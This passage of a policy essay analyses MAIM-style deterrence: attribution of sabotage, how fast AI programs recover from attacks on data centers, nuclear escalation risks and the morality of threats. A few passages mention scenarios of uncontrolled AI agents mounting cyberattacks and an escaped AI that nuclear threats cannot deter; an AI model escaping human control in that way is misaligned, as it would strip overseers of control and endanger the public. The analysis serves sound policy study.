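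Wrongful punishment also weakens deterrence, because a government that retaliates against its usual suspect after every failure gives that suspect less reason to hold back. If the victim has a 15 percent chance of blaming the state for somebody else's attack, holding back lowers the state's expected loss by only 15, and the cyberattack becomes worthwhile again.

AI could make this mistake more common. In their critique, Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's communications, coding style and operating methods. A third country might sabotage an American project and leave evidence pointing to China. They also imagine an attack by a swarm of AI systems with no clear operator, which might leave nobody to punish.

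Predd and colleagues ran four crisis exercises that began with a huge cyberattack on the United States, which the government was struggling to trace. Participants playing senior American officials wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system that had escaped control. In the second half, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Many participants thought the government would need help from AI companies, and it would also have needed information from the owners of the affected networks.

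Four discussions are not much evidence about how a real government would behave. The officials also knew that they were under attack, while the owner of a failed training run might not know. Faulty chips and programming errors can also make a training run fail, so the owner would first have to establish that there had been an attack. If it took a month to rule out an accident, retaliation would start a month late, even if the culprit was then easy to identify.

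Mueller thinks better tools for tracing attacks are clearly worth having because they make punishment more certain without giving a state any new way to attack its rivals. Mueller also warns governments against secretly attacking a serious adversary unless they are confident that the attack is worthwhile and are ready for the consequences of being exposed.

### The dispute over retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work and look for each in MAIM. They find that four are missing: a clear act to respond to, clear warning of an attack, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether the ability to retaliate would survive, whether retaliation would succeed and whether states could keep control of their AI.

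The list mixes two different comparisons. When Wildeford and Delaney look for a clear act to respond to, they treat building dangerous AI as the counterpart of a nuclear attack, and sabotage as the retaliation. On that view, attribution should be fairly easy, because the owner of a giant data center is usually known. But when they discuss attribution, they worry about attacks carried out with AI, which might be impossible to trace. Similarly, they ask whether the victim of an AI attack could still strike back, which is about deterring the saboteur, and then whether sabotage would stop a project, which is about deterring the builder.

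Mazarr focuses on the would-be attacker, and argues that MAIM inverts MAD because it lacks the fear of retaliation that restrained both superpowers. He acknowledges that both experimented with weapons for a first strike, but believes their senior leaders always understood that large nuclear attacks were futile. To reproduce that restraint, he would protect AI projects and preserve the ability to retaliate with a wide range of tools, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

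Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of a different kind of deterrence. They say MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because it relies on preemption and even anonymous sabotage can discourage a builder. They add that MAD has worked even though reality has often strained its assumptions.

This answer is right about the builder, but it changes who is being deterred. MAD deters a state from attacking by threatening retaliation, while MAIM deters a state from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. The threat of sabotage gives the saboteur no reason to hold back, and a saboteur may be mistaken about which projects are dangerous or may simply want to slow a competitor. MIRI expects the United States and China each to be both builder and saboteur, so each would need both kinds of restraint.

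Attribution is also more useful to MAIM than Hendrycks and Khoja allow. They want early, mild attacks to serve as warnings that the builder has crossed a line. If the builder doesn't know who spoiled its training run, it doesn't know whose line it crossed or whom to negotiate with. But if the saboteur identifies itself, the builder also knows whom to punish. So a saboteur has to choose between sending a clear warning and staying safe from retaliation, at least while its identity is in doubt.

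### What would restrain the saboteur

Retaliation is one possible restraint on sabotage, but it defeats MAIM if it is too effective. Delaney thinks China is less likely to attack American AI if it expects the United States to escalate strongly. So for people who would rather see the United States race than submit to sabotage, he suggests a credible commitment to severe retaliation. He and Wildeford describe a fuller version in which the United States promises massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects and makes their progress hard to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. If it worked, it would protect an intelligence recursion as effectively as ordinary research.

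A more moderate punishment might deter sabotage of ordinary AI projects but not of a recursion. Suppose a saboteur gains 15 by disrupting a rival's ordinary project and 80 by stopping a recursion. If its expected loss from retaliation is 40, it will leave the ordinary project alone but still attack the recursion. If it has only a 50 percent chance of being caught, the punishment itself would have to be 80 to produce that expected loss.

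This works only if the saboteur can tell the projects apart. With an expected loss of 40, it will attack any project that it thinks has more than about a 38 percent chance of being a recursion, so many of its targets could be harmless. Inspections would help it distinguish between projects, as well as decide when to strike.

It is also hard to see who would keep the punishment moderate, since the builder decides how severely to retaliate. A builder secretly pursuing a recursion would want the saboteur to expect a loss of more than 80. It could defend severe retaliation as protection for ordinary research, and its rivals would have trouble showing otherwise.

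## How much of an AI program survives an attack

The faster an AI program can recover from sabotage, the less its owner has to fear from a rival's threats. Recovery time depends on what the attack destroyed. A developer can copy a model in minutes but may need years to replace a power supply.

### Copying, moving and replacing the parts

A training run mainly produces the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The owner could send them to another country in 27 minutes over a line carrying ten gigabits a second. Developers also periodically save the full state of a training run so that they can resume after a fault. A saved state might be seven times as large as the weights and take about three hours to send. A developer that sent a saved state abroad every day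 would lose little more than a day's training if a missile destroyed the data center, provided it had other chips to continue on.

Covert sabotage could set a developer back further, because a developer that failed to notice it would save the damage in its backups. MIRI expects developers to notice, since they track a model's performance closely during training. If they took three weeks to notice, they would lose about three weeks of progress. Each backup of the weights also gives a thief another chance to steal them.

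Code is even easier to copy than weights, but much of a laboratory's knowledge, such as which experiments failed and how to keep 100,000 chips working together, is in its employees' heads. Those employees can move to another office at short notice. Several companies employ people with similar skills, so killing or scaring off a few dozen researchers would probably slow a country's AI work much less than it would slow one laboratory.

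Chips are expensive, and most of the best ones come from factories in Taiwan with long backlogs of orders. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest known AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts of power. About three-quarters of the computing power in Epoch's sample was in the United States. An owner that loses chips can rent others and truck any that survive to a new building.

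The building itself may not take long to construct. xAI said it built the first half of Colossus in 122 days in 2024, using an empty factory. In Abilene, Texas, builders started work in June 2024 on a campus meant to reach 1.2 gigawatts, and the first chips arrived about a year later.

Power equipment can take longer to replace. In 2025, buyers of large transformers commonly waited two years or more, and manufacturers of large gas turbines had several years of orders to fill. xAI avoided some of the wait in Memphis by bringing in turbines on trailers. That would be much harder at the data center complex planned in the UAE. The complex would need 5 gigawatts, more than the output of two Hoover Dams, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

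### Six months after the Gulf attacks

The data centers that Iran hit in March 2026 took far longer to recover than these construction times would suggest. In mid-September, damaged AWS sites in the UAE and Bahrain were still mostly offline, and AWS had given no completion date for repairs. On September 15, it announced that it could not restore anything customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Bahrain region was also effectively offline, with damage in several zones. Customers who had copies in other regions could continue working there, but some of the others lost their data permanently.

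CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that dividing a region into zones gives only limited protection when an attack physically destroys several sites in it. If three sites each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three fail in the same year is one in a million. That calculation doesn't apply to an attack, which can target all three on the same night. To protect a model from a war, a developer would need backups in a distant region, where storing a copy of the weights is cheap but duplicating the chips is very expensive.

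A bombed training center might not take as long to recover. Amazon could serve its customers from elsewhere and had little reason to return quickly to a site within range of Iranian drones. A government that feared losing a race would spend more and might rebuild somewhere safer, but private investors may be more cautious. OpenAI had planned to take a fifth of the 5-gigawatt UAE complex but had not signed a lease by September. The UAE was also considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja had relied on large data centers being too difficult to bury.

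### How much capability is lost with a building

After losing a data center, a developer with good backups still has its models and methods but fewer chips. How much the lost chips matter depends on how much computation a leading model needs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some of these were among the most capable models anywhere. The figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the initial training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Someone replying to the post notes that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

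A chip common in 2024 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train needs about 2.9 million chip-days. A hypothetical company has 400,000 such chips: 200,000 at one site, 25,000 at each of four others and 2,000 at each of fifty small ones. The table shows how long the company would need to train such a model after losing its largest sites.

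| Sites destroyed | Time at the largest remaining site | Time using all remaining chips together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days | 7 days |
| The largest | 116 days | 14 days |
| The five largest | About 4 years | 29 days |

If the company can link distant sites, losing three-quarters of its chips adds only about three weeks. Linking them is possible, since Google trained Gemini Ultra in 2023 on chips in several data centers, but it is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly. The last column assumes that this exchange causes no delay. A company that couldn't link its sites would have to gather its scattered chips in one building, which might take some months.

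The same example helps answer Mazarr's objection about hitting hundreds of AI targets without nuclear weapons. A saboteur would need to hit hundreds of targets to cripple the whole industry. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller agrees that the American industry's size and variety already make it hard to attack effectively. But to stop one training run, a saboteur may need to hit only a handful of sites, if few are large enough to run it.

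Better algorithms would give the saboteur more sites to worry about. If a dangerous model took only 10²⁵ operations to train, one of the company's 25,000-chip sites could train it in 12 days, and even a site with 2,000 chips could do it in about five months. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for regulating large developers' models. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. backslashN worries that clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models, or may already be able to, and such clusters would be as hard for a saboteur to find as for an inspector.

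A laboratory needs chips for experiments as well as for training finished models, and an intelligence recursion would also need them to run thousands of AI researchers at once. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Destroying half of a laboratory's chips could therefore slow a recursion considerably, even if the other half were more than enough to train the next model.

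Over a longer period, better algorithms can make up for lost chips. Suppose they cut the computation needed for a given capability by three quarters every year. After six months, a developer that lost half its chips and replaced none could train the same model as quickly as it could before the attack. If it lost 90 percent, it would need about 20 months to reach that point. Both figures are probably too low, because the developer would have fewer chips for finding better algorithms.

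A rival that escaped the attack would keep improving. The victim would regain its old capabilities but still be behind until it replaced its chips. Sabotage may therefore be more useful to a state that wants to win the race than to one that wants to prevent a dangerous capability from ever existing.

### What sabotage did to weapons programs

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it. The raid's defenders credit it with keeping Saddam Hussein from getting a bomb, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, argues that Iraq had no real weapons program before the attack and started a secret one because of it. The new program relied on enriching uranium, which was slower and harder than using a reactor, but by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.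 War and inspections then stopped the program.

Stuxnet, malicious code widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009. Iran replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines. The Obama administration internally estimated the delay at 18 months to two years. Skeptics pointed out that Iran was soon enriching uranium faster than before. MIRI cites Stuxnet as a warning against expecting too much of similar attacks on AI hardware, since it probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. AI chips are also more varied than the centrifuges were, and different companies operate them. The chips' owners could stop an attack from spreading by turning off the power. MIRI thinks it would also be hard to reach enough of the hardware with missiles.

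Estimates of the damage from the June 2025 attacks on Iran varied even more. Israel began the attacks, killing more than a dozen nuclear scientists, and the United States then bombed the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said the enrichment facilities had been obliterated. An early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the attacks had set the nuclear program back by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild the key facilities. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. His inspectors could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent. The United States and Israel were attacking Iran again eight months later.

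Some of these estimates measure different things. Rebuilding a large enrichment plant takes much longer than producing enough material for one bomb from surviving uranium. Estimates for AI could differ in the same way. A ruined data center might take two years to replace, but its owner might need only two months to produce something dangerous from a saved model and borrowed chips. The owner could also copy the model, whereas Iran could only move its enriched uranium.

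The three cases support MIRI's claim that sabotage delays a program rather than ending it, though three cases are very few. A saboteur that could keep attacking might still prevent a program from ever finishing. Suppose a project needs another 12 months of work and each attack delays it by nine months. With one attack a year, the project advances three months a year and takes four years to finish, while an attack every nine months keeps it from ever finishing. Repeated attacks are likely to get harder, however. Iraq kept its later program secret, and Iran had built the Fordow plant inside a mountain.

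### Missile defense or missile silos?

MAIM's supporters and their critics at RAND disagree about whether states should protect AI projects, and both cite the Cold War. Cold War strategists generally favored protecting missiles but not cities. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 at first let each superpower defend its capital and one field of missile silos. After the limit fell to one site, the Soviet Union kept its defenses around Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota.

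MAIM's supporters treat hardening a data center as the equivalent of building a missile defense because they see the builder of superintelligence as the potential aggressor. A state would be more willing to start a recursion if rivals could not reach its data centers, just as it would be more willing to launch missiles if its cities were safe.

Frelinger and Mueller also base their AGI Rideout strategy on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry, but draw the opposite conclusion. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack meant absorbing it before responding, which only a country with well-protected forces could do. Frelinger and Mueller want the American AI industry to be similarly hard to knock out. An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists hardening, redundancy, dispersal and protection for staff among their measures. It also describes a proposed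 agency to respond to rivals' AI-enabled weapons and a new intelligence center to watch for them.

Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, combines a mutual promise not to attack with resilience and enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind. Resilience here includes protecting AI projects, strengthening cybersecurity across society, improving disaster recovery, and preparing to work with damaged systems. In both RAND strategies the main danger is the saboteur, and an exposed data center, like an exposed missile, tempts an enemy to strike.

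The comparison with missiles has a serious weakness, because a protected AI project might let its owner win outright. Polaris submarines protected the American power to retaliate, but they did not let the United States defeat the Soviet Union without disastrous losses of its own. If an AI project could do that, protecting it would be closer to perfecting a first strike than to hiding a submarine. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* similarly objects to Rideout that a rival whose AI kept improving itself might pull so far ahead that a resilient program would be irrelevant even if it survived every attack.

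The comparison with missile defense also fails because the losses differ so much in scale. Soviet leaders could expect to lose tens of millions of people if they attacked the United States, while the owner of an exposed data center can expect to lose some chips and some months of work. If the owner has good backups, leaving the data center exposed may do little to stop the owner from racing.

The 1972 treaty also mostly accepted a vulnerability that neither side could have escaped. Mueller argues that this vulnerability came far more from the physics of missile defense than from any American desire to be vulnerable. He adds that the nuclear case may be unique because a few warheads can do so much damage. Making the American AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure a rival would be physically difficult because of its scale and redundancy, and politically difficult because private companies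 own most of it.

McNamara judged missile defense by whether the other side could overcome it for less than it cost to build. The same test gives mixed results for AI. A drone costing tens of thousands of dollars can disable a building worth hundreds of millions, which favors the attacker. But storing another copy of a model costs almost nothing, and an attacker would have to find and destroy every copy.

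Backups would also make a treaty against protecting AI hard to verify. The superpowers could monitor missile defenses by satellite because the large radars took years to build and were difficult to hide. Satellites could probably detect bunkers and air defenses at data centers too, but they can't show whether a company has sent its latest model to a server abroad. MAIM's supporters also want to stop terrorists and other states from stealing model weights. Vetting employees and isolating networks would help prevent theft, but would also make covert sabotage harder.

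Mueller points out that a country pays most of the cost of protection in advance, whether or not anyone ever attacks. Partial protection may be worth little, because an attacker can target whatever remains exposed. Companies may refuse to give up efficiency to guard against a danger they do not believe in. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* doubts that Rideout would be as cheap as its supporters suggest, and warns that China might see hardening as preparation for a breakout. Both criticisms are plausible, although new bunkers might alarm China more than ordinary backups would.

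MAIM's view of protection is stronger if one project could win a decisive lead and would need a few enormous sites that take years to replace. Rivals could then stop the project by attacking those sites, and hardening them would take away that ability. The RAND view is stronger if AI advances gradually and a damaged program can recover within months, because an attack would then achieve little and risk war. The Gulf attacks are some evidence that damaged buildings take a long time to repair. Kaplan's figures suggest that a developer may be able to keep going with fewer buildings, which would weaken MAIM's threat whether or not anyone adopts the RAND strategies.

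A government might try to protect the AI services its economy uses and leave only its largest training clusters exposed. Rivals could then stop a recursion without shutting down hospitals and banks. This would work only as long as a recursion needed the largest clusters. If a company could run one on the spare chips it kept for serving customers, protecting those chips would protect the recursion too.

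## How nuclear weapons restrain or permit sabotage

MAIM would leave nuclear arsenals in place, so each side could still destroy the other's cities while also threatening its data centers. This might discourage sabotage, because a government that attacked an AI project would have to worry that retaliation could escalate to nuclear war.

Nuclear deterrence might make sabotage easier to use. If both governments are determined to avoid nuclear war, a saboteur can expect a limited response to a limited attack. The more confident they are that neither will start a nuclear war, the safer smaller attacks look. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the paradox among the Cold War ideas that remain useful for thinking about AI.

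Nuclear powers have sometimes tolerated serious attacks. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields where Russia kept nuclear-capable bombers. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026) compiles official statements, including Russia's stated conditions for using nuclear weapons, one of which is an attack on critical infrastructure that would disrupt its nuclear response. Russia did not respond to the drone attack with nuclear weapons. Because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, this is better evidence of how loosely governments apply their doctrines than of how two nuclear powers would treat each other.

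Fear of nuclear war probably restrains some kinds of sabotage much more than others. States routinely carry out cyberattacks on each other. A Chinese missile attack on a data center in Texas would be far more dangerous. It would kill people, and Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell whether China's long-range missiles were carrying conventional or nuclear warheads. American leaders would have to decide how to respond before the missiles landed.

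### Would a state risk its cities over a data center?

A threat to start a nuclear war over a data center is hard to believe if the other side can retaliate. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, similarly argue that the United States could not credibly threaten a nuclear strike to stop the Russian invasion of Ukraine, because too little was at stake for Americans to risk a Russian counterstrike.

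A threat can work even if it only raises the chance of nuclear war. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compares an intense crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid an opponent with stronger conventional forces.

Suppose a nuclear war would do a state N units of harm, and losing the dispute would do it S units. To avoid losing the dispute, the state should accept at most about an S/N chance of nuclear war. If N is 1,000 and a ruined data center would do its owner 10 units of harm, the owner should accept a risk of at most 1 percent. A saboteur that expects 300 units of harm if the project succeeds should accept up to 30 percent, so the owner would back down first. But if the owner also believes that its survival depends on finishing the project before its rival, its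 S may be 300 too, and both sides might accept a very dangerous level of risk.

American policy allows for a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. Like the 2010 review, the Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* limited nuclear use to "extreme circumstances". But NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, points out that the 2018 review added two sentences that greatly widened what could count as extreme. Under these additions, extreme circumstances could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on American or allied civilians or infrastructure and attacks on nuclear forces or their command and warning systems.

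At the Department of Defense's *News Briefing on the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), a reporter asked whether the United States was prepared to answer a damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. John Rood, the undersecretary for policy, replied that it would depend on the context and that some ambiguity helped deterrence. If an attack did substantial harm to Americans and their infrastructure, he said, the response might "perhaps" include nuclear weapons.

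The policy has changed little since. In its 2022 review, the Biden administration kept the possibility of a nuclear response but described a "narrow range" of attacks that might justify one. In March 2026, Elbridge Colby, who now has Rood's former job, told senators that there would be no new posture review and that the first Trump administration's declaratory policy had been very good (Liang 2026, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). In August, Colby and the head of US Strategic Command confirmed that the policy would stay the same (Liang 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*).

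None of these statements settles whether an attack on an AI project would count. A data center is infrastructure, but a spoiled training run that harmed nobody would hardly be an extreme circumstance. An attack that cut off power to several states would be a stronger candidate, as would an attack on a data center that helped run nuclear command or warning systems, even if the saboteur was targeting only an AI model in the same building.

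Colby doubts that threats of very large nuclear attacks are believable. He said in August that a president would probably refuse to use an option far out of proportion to the dispute. He wants limited nuclear options for what he calls "non-existential" interests (Arms Control Association, 2026). Smaller weapons might make nuclear retaliation for severe sabotage a little more believable, but the United States would still be using nuclear weapons first, against a country that could destroy American cities.

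China pledged in its 2019 defense white paper not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and repeated the commitment in another white paper in November 2025. The later paper describes the purpose of China's arsenal as deterring other countries from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against it. Taken literally, the pledge means that the United States could sabotage a Chinese AI project without risking nuclear retaliation, while China could not be sure of the same if it sabotaged an American one. The pledge would also rule out the most extreme attacks on Delaney's list, which are tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and high-altitude nuclear explosions over the United States.

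An American planner could not rely completely on China's no-first-use pledge. China could break it without warning, and its leaders would be most tempted to if they thought the state's survival was in danger. MAIM's supporters expect states to use sabotage in that same situation.

### Delaney's three steps

Delaney's estimate that MAIM has about a 25 percent chance of slowing American AI depends on three steps. Nuclear weapons affect each step, but not always in the same direction.

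| Step | Estimate | What it assumes | Effect of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to be almost powerless if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | The American lead is large, and Chinese leaders notice it in time and understand what it means | Lower the estimate, because China could still threaten American cities |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China distrusts American promises, can do enough damage and will take the risk | Lower the estimate, because the attacks might escalate |
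| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | The attacks keep working, and American leaders care more about avoiding war than about dominance | Raise the estimate, because war could destroy American cities |

Delaney treats the steps as largely independent when multiplying the estimates, but the multiplication does not require independence, because each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The harder problem is estimating the third step. China is more likely to attack if it expects the United States to back down, so an attack would probably be some evidence that the United States will do so. Raising the last estimate to 80 percent would bring the combined probability to about 34 percent.

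The first step is the most speculative. By "almost powerless", Delaney means that the Communist Party has lost power or that China is no longer a great power. He thinks China would follow American progress closely, but notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. One reader replied that 70 percent was much too high, because elderly party leaders would find the idea outlandish and Chinese companies would keep assuring them that they were not far behind.

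Another reader put the first step at 90 percent and the chance of mild Chinese sabotage at 95 percent, but direct strikes at 20 percent. The same reader suggested that American officials who wanted to punish China could retaliate by stepping up their own cyberattacks instead of starting a war. If so, fear of nuclear war might lead to years of sabotage that neither side allowed to become very destructive.

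### Could superintelligence make one side's cities safe?

The fear behind MAIM is that a state with superintelligence would no longer have to worry about nuclear retaliation. Goldstein and Salib cite a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI could use sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy described three ways a state could take away a rival's second strike. It could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons, cut the communications that would carry a launch order, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. They think AI could help with all three, but that none is likely to work well enough.

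Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to find them. But the defender could play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, and an attacker would have to find every real submarine at about the same time, because a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. AI may be better at finding missile launchers on trucks than at finding submarines, because it can search huge numbers of satellite images, but the defender can respond by using netting and decoys and driving the trucks faster.

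Fearon's main argument is that a disarming attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse together. If an attacker has to destroy 300 weapons, with an independent 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one survives. Better AI would improve the attacker's simulations, but they would still depend on what the attacker knows about the enemy's weapons and plans.

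Some of Fearon's countermeasures need no advanced AI. A general who chooses a route by tossing a coin in private is unpredictable even to a superintelligence. If oceans became transparent, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal.

Winter-Levy finds cyberattacks on nuclear command systems the hardest threat to assess. Malware might delay an order to launch while the attacker hunted for the victim's weapons. But the attacker could not safely test the malware on the real network, since the victim might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. Some retaliation might not need an order from surviving leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make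 retaliation possible even if its leaders were dead.

Missile defense is difficult because an intercontinental missile arrives in about 30 minutes and decoys usually cost much less than interceptors. Even a perfect missile defense might not protect cities. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles, and Fearon points out that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's country.

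### The argument for a disarming strike

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. Pimpale's longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, requires only that AI speed up military research and make known technologies much cheaper, not that it be superintelligent.

In Pimpale's scenario, the attack comes without warning in peacetime, when most of the victim's missiles, bombers and submarines are at known bases and Russian and Chinese mobile launchers are in their garrisons, so the attacker has to find only a few submarines at sea. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast, or weapons already in orbit, could hit inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response.

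The attacker would then have to shoot down any missiles that survived. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of success. If four interceptors engage each incoming missile and their failures are independent, they have about a 96 percent chance of stopping it. But the 44 could then engage only 11 missiles, with about a 63 percent chance of stopping all of them. Pimpale thinks AI could make it affordable to build thousands more interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space, and estimates that a state with a sufficient lead could be ready in two to five years.

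This is the strongest version of the case against Fearon, because it reduces the number of weapons the attacker has to find. But it depends heavily on surprise, since a government that noticed 100,000 interceptors going into orbit could send more submarines to sea and disperse its launchers long before the system was complete. Pimpale replies that the state with better AI could disguise some of its preparations and adapt to countermeasures faster than the victim could invent them, but acknowledges that factories, tests and launches would still take time.

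How far nuclear weapons restrain an attacker depends largely on how many surviving warheads it would accept. Winter-Levy says most academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russian or Chinese weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States. But the US government has long held that losing two cities is much better than losing 20, which might make an imperfect strike more tempting in a war that seemed about to turn nuclear anyway. Liang cites an NBC News report that the Pentagon's current nuclear strategy review would give less weight to limiting such losses. Colby has said that since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, neither will be able to "absolutely dominate".

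Lalwani and Winter-Levy think the greatest danger would come if AI advanced faster than nuclear forces could adapt. A rival could see new interceptors and underwater sensors but might miss an improvement in the software that analyzed intelligence the United States was already collecting. Even then, a president would have to trust an untested system enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons. The United States did not use its brief nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, though its leaders understood those weapons far better than anyone understands superintelligence.

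Present evidence favors Fearon's side of the argument. An attacker would need several difficult systems to work together the first time, while the defender might need only one surviving submarine. This conclusion is weaker if AI advances very rapidly, because many of the countermeasures take months or years.

### What this means for the saboteur

If Fearon is right, a state has less reason to sabotage its rival's AI, because it could still threaten the rival's cities after losing the race. If this reduces the saboteur's expected loss in the earlier example from 300 to 50, the highest risk of nuclear war it should accept falls from 30 percent to 5 percent. At that level, a missile attack on a data center might be too dangerous, but a cyberattack might still be worthwhile.

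Nuclear weapons would not remove every reason for sabotage. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with the best AI to win more proxy wars even if it cannot invade a nuclear power. China might therefore fear losing influence in the South China Sea even if it felt sure of its survival. Nuclear weapons also offer little protection against an AI system that has escaped human control, since threats to destroy cities may not deter it. Fearon says he has no considered view on that danger.

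If Fearon is wrong, nuclear weapons would restrain sabotage only for a time. Suppose the United States is two years from being able to protect its cities. China can still threaten them today, which gives American leaders a reason to respond cautiously to sabotage. In two years they would have much less to fear, and China might have no deterrent left. China would therefore have a reason to act during those two years and accept risks it would normally avoid. The United States would have a reason to avoid a confrontation until its defenses were ready.

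The danger is real even if China is wrong about this. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI will give any country such an advantage, but warn that rivals might accept a risk of nuclear war if they believed their survival was at stake. They propose that the United States credibly commit not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, for example by writing respect for foreign sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow. They admit that such commitments would be hard to believe if the United States were certain to gain overwhelming power, since a future government might abandon them. The commitments might be enough if China already doubted that the United States could or would disarm it.

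A worried state could protect its nuclear forces instead of attacking AI projects. The 2018 review takes this approach for the United States, noting that a breakthrough that made American nuclear forces or their command systems highly vulnerable would dramatically change what forces the country needed. Keeping another submarine at sea is expensive but much less likely to start a war than bombing a data center.

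Other protective measures are more dangerous. Goldstein and Salib suggest that frightened governments might let more officers launch nuclear weapons or build systems that launch them automatically. Either step could preserve the threat of retaliation, but it would also increase the chance of an accidental nuclear war. A state would be most tempted to take such steps if it could not tell whether its rival's AI had already found its submarines, and the same uncertainty would make sabotage tempting.

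## The morality of threatening cities and threatening data centers

Under mutual assured destruction, officers in missile fields and submarines stood ready to kill tens of millions of people who had little or no say in the decisions that might lead to war. Philosophers and theologians argued for decades about whether a country could be justified in keeping those officers ready, even if doing so prevented a war. A threat to wreck data centers looks much easier to justify because the state making it need not plan to kill anybody, though how much easier depends on what was wrong with the nuclear threat.

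### Kavka's paradox

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagined a superpower that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its rival would probably discover a bluff through spies or leaks, so the superpower must really intend to retaliate. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of civilians, set back the world's recovery and perhaps produce enough fallout to wipe out humanity. The superpower knows that it would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

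The paradox follows from four premises:

1. Killing a city's people is wrong, even in retaliation.
2. It is wrong to intend what one knows it would be wrong to do, even if one intends to do it only in certain circumstances.
3. Intending to retaliate may be the only way to prevent an unjust attack that would do at least roughly as much harm.
4. When that much is at stake, it is right to do what will probably prevent the disaster, as long as there is only a small risk of committing an atrocity oneself.

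Premises 1 and 2 imply that intending to retaliate is wrong, while premises 3 and 4 imply that it is right. Suppose that without a threat there is a 20 percent chance of an attack that kills 100 million people. The threat lowers that chance to 1 percent, but if the attack came, retaliation would kill another 100 million. The threat therefore cuts expected deaths from 20 million to 2 million, but it creates a 1 percent chance that the defender commits a massacre.

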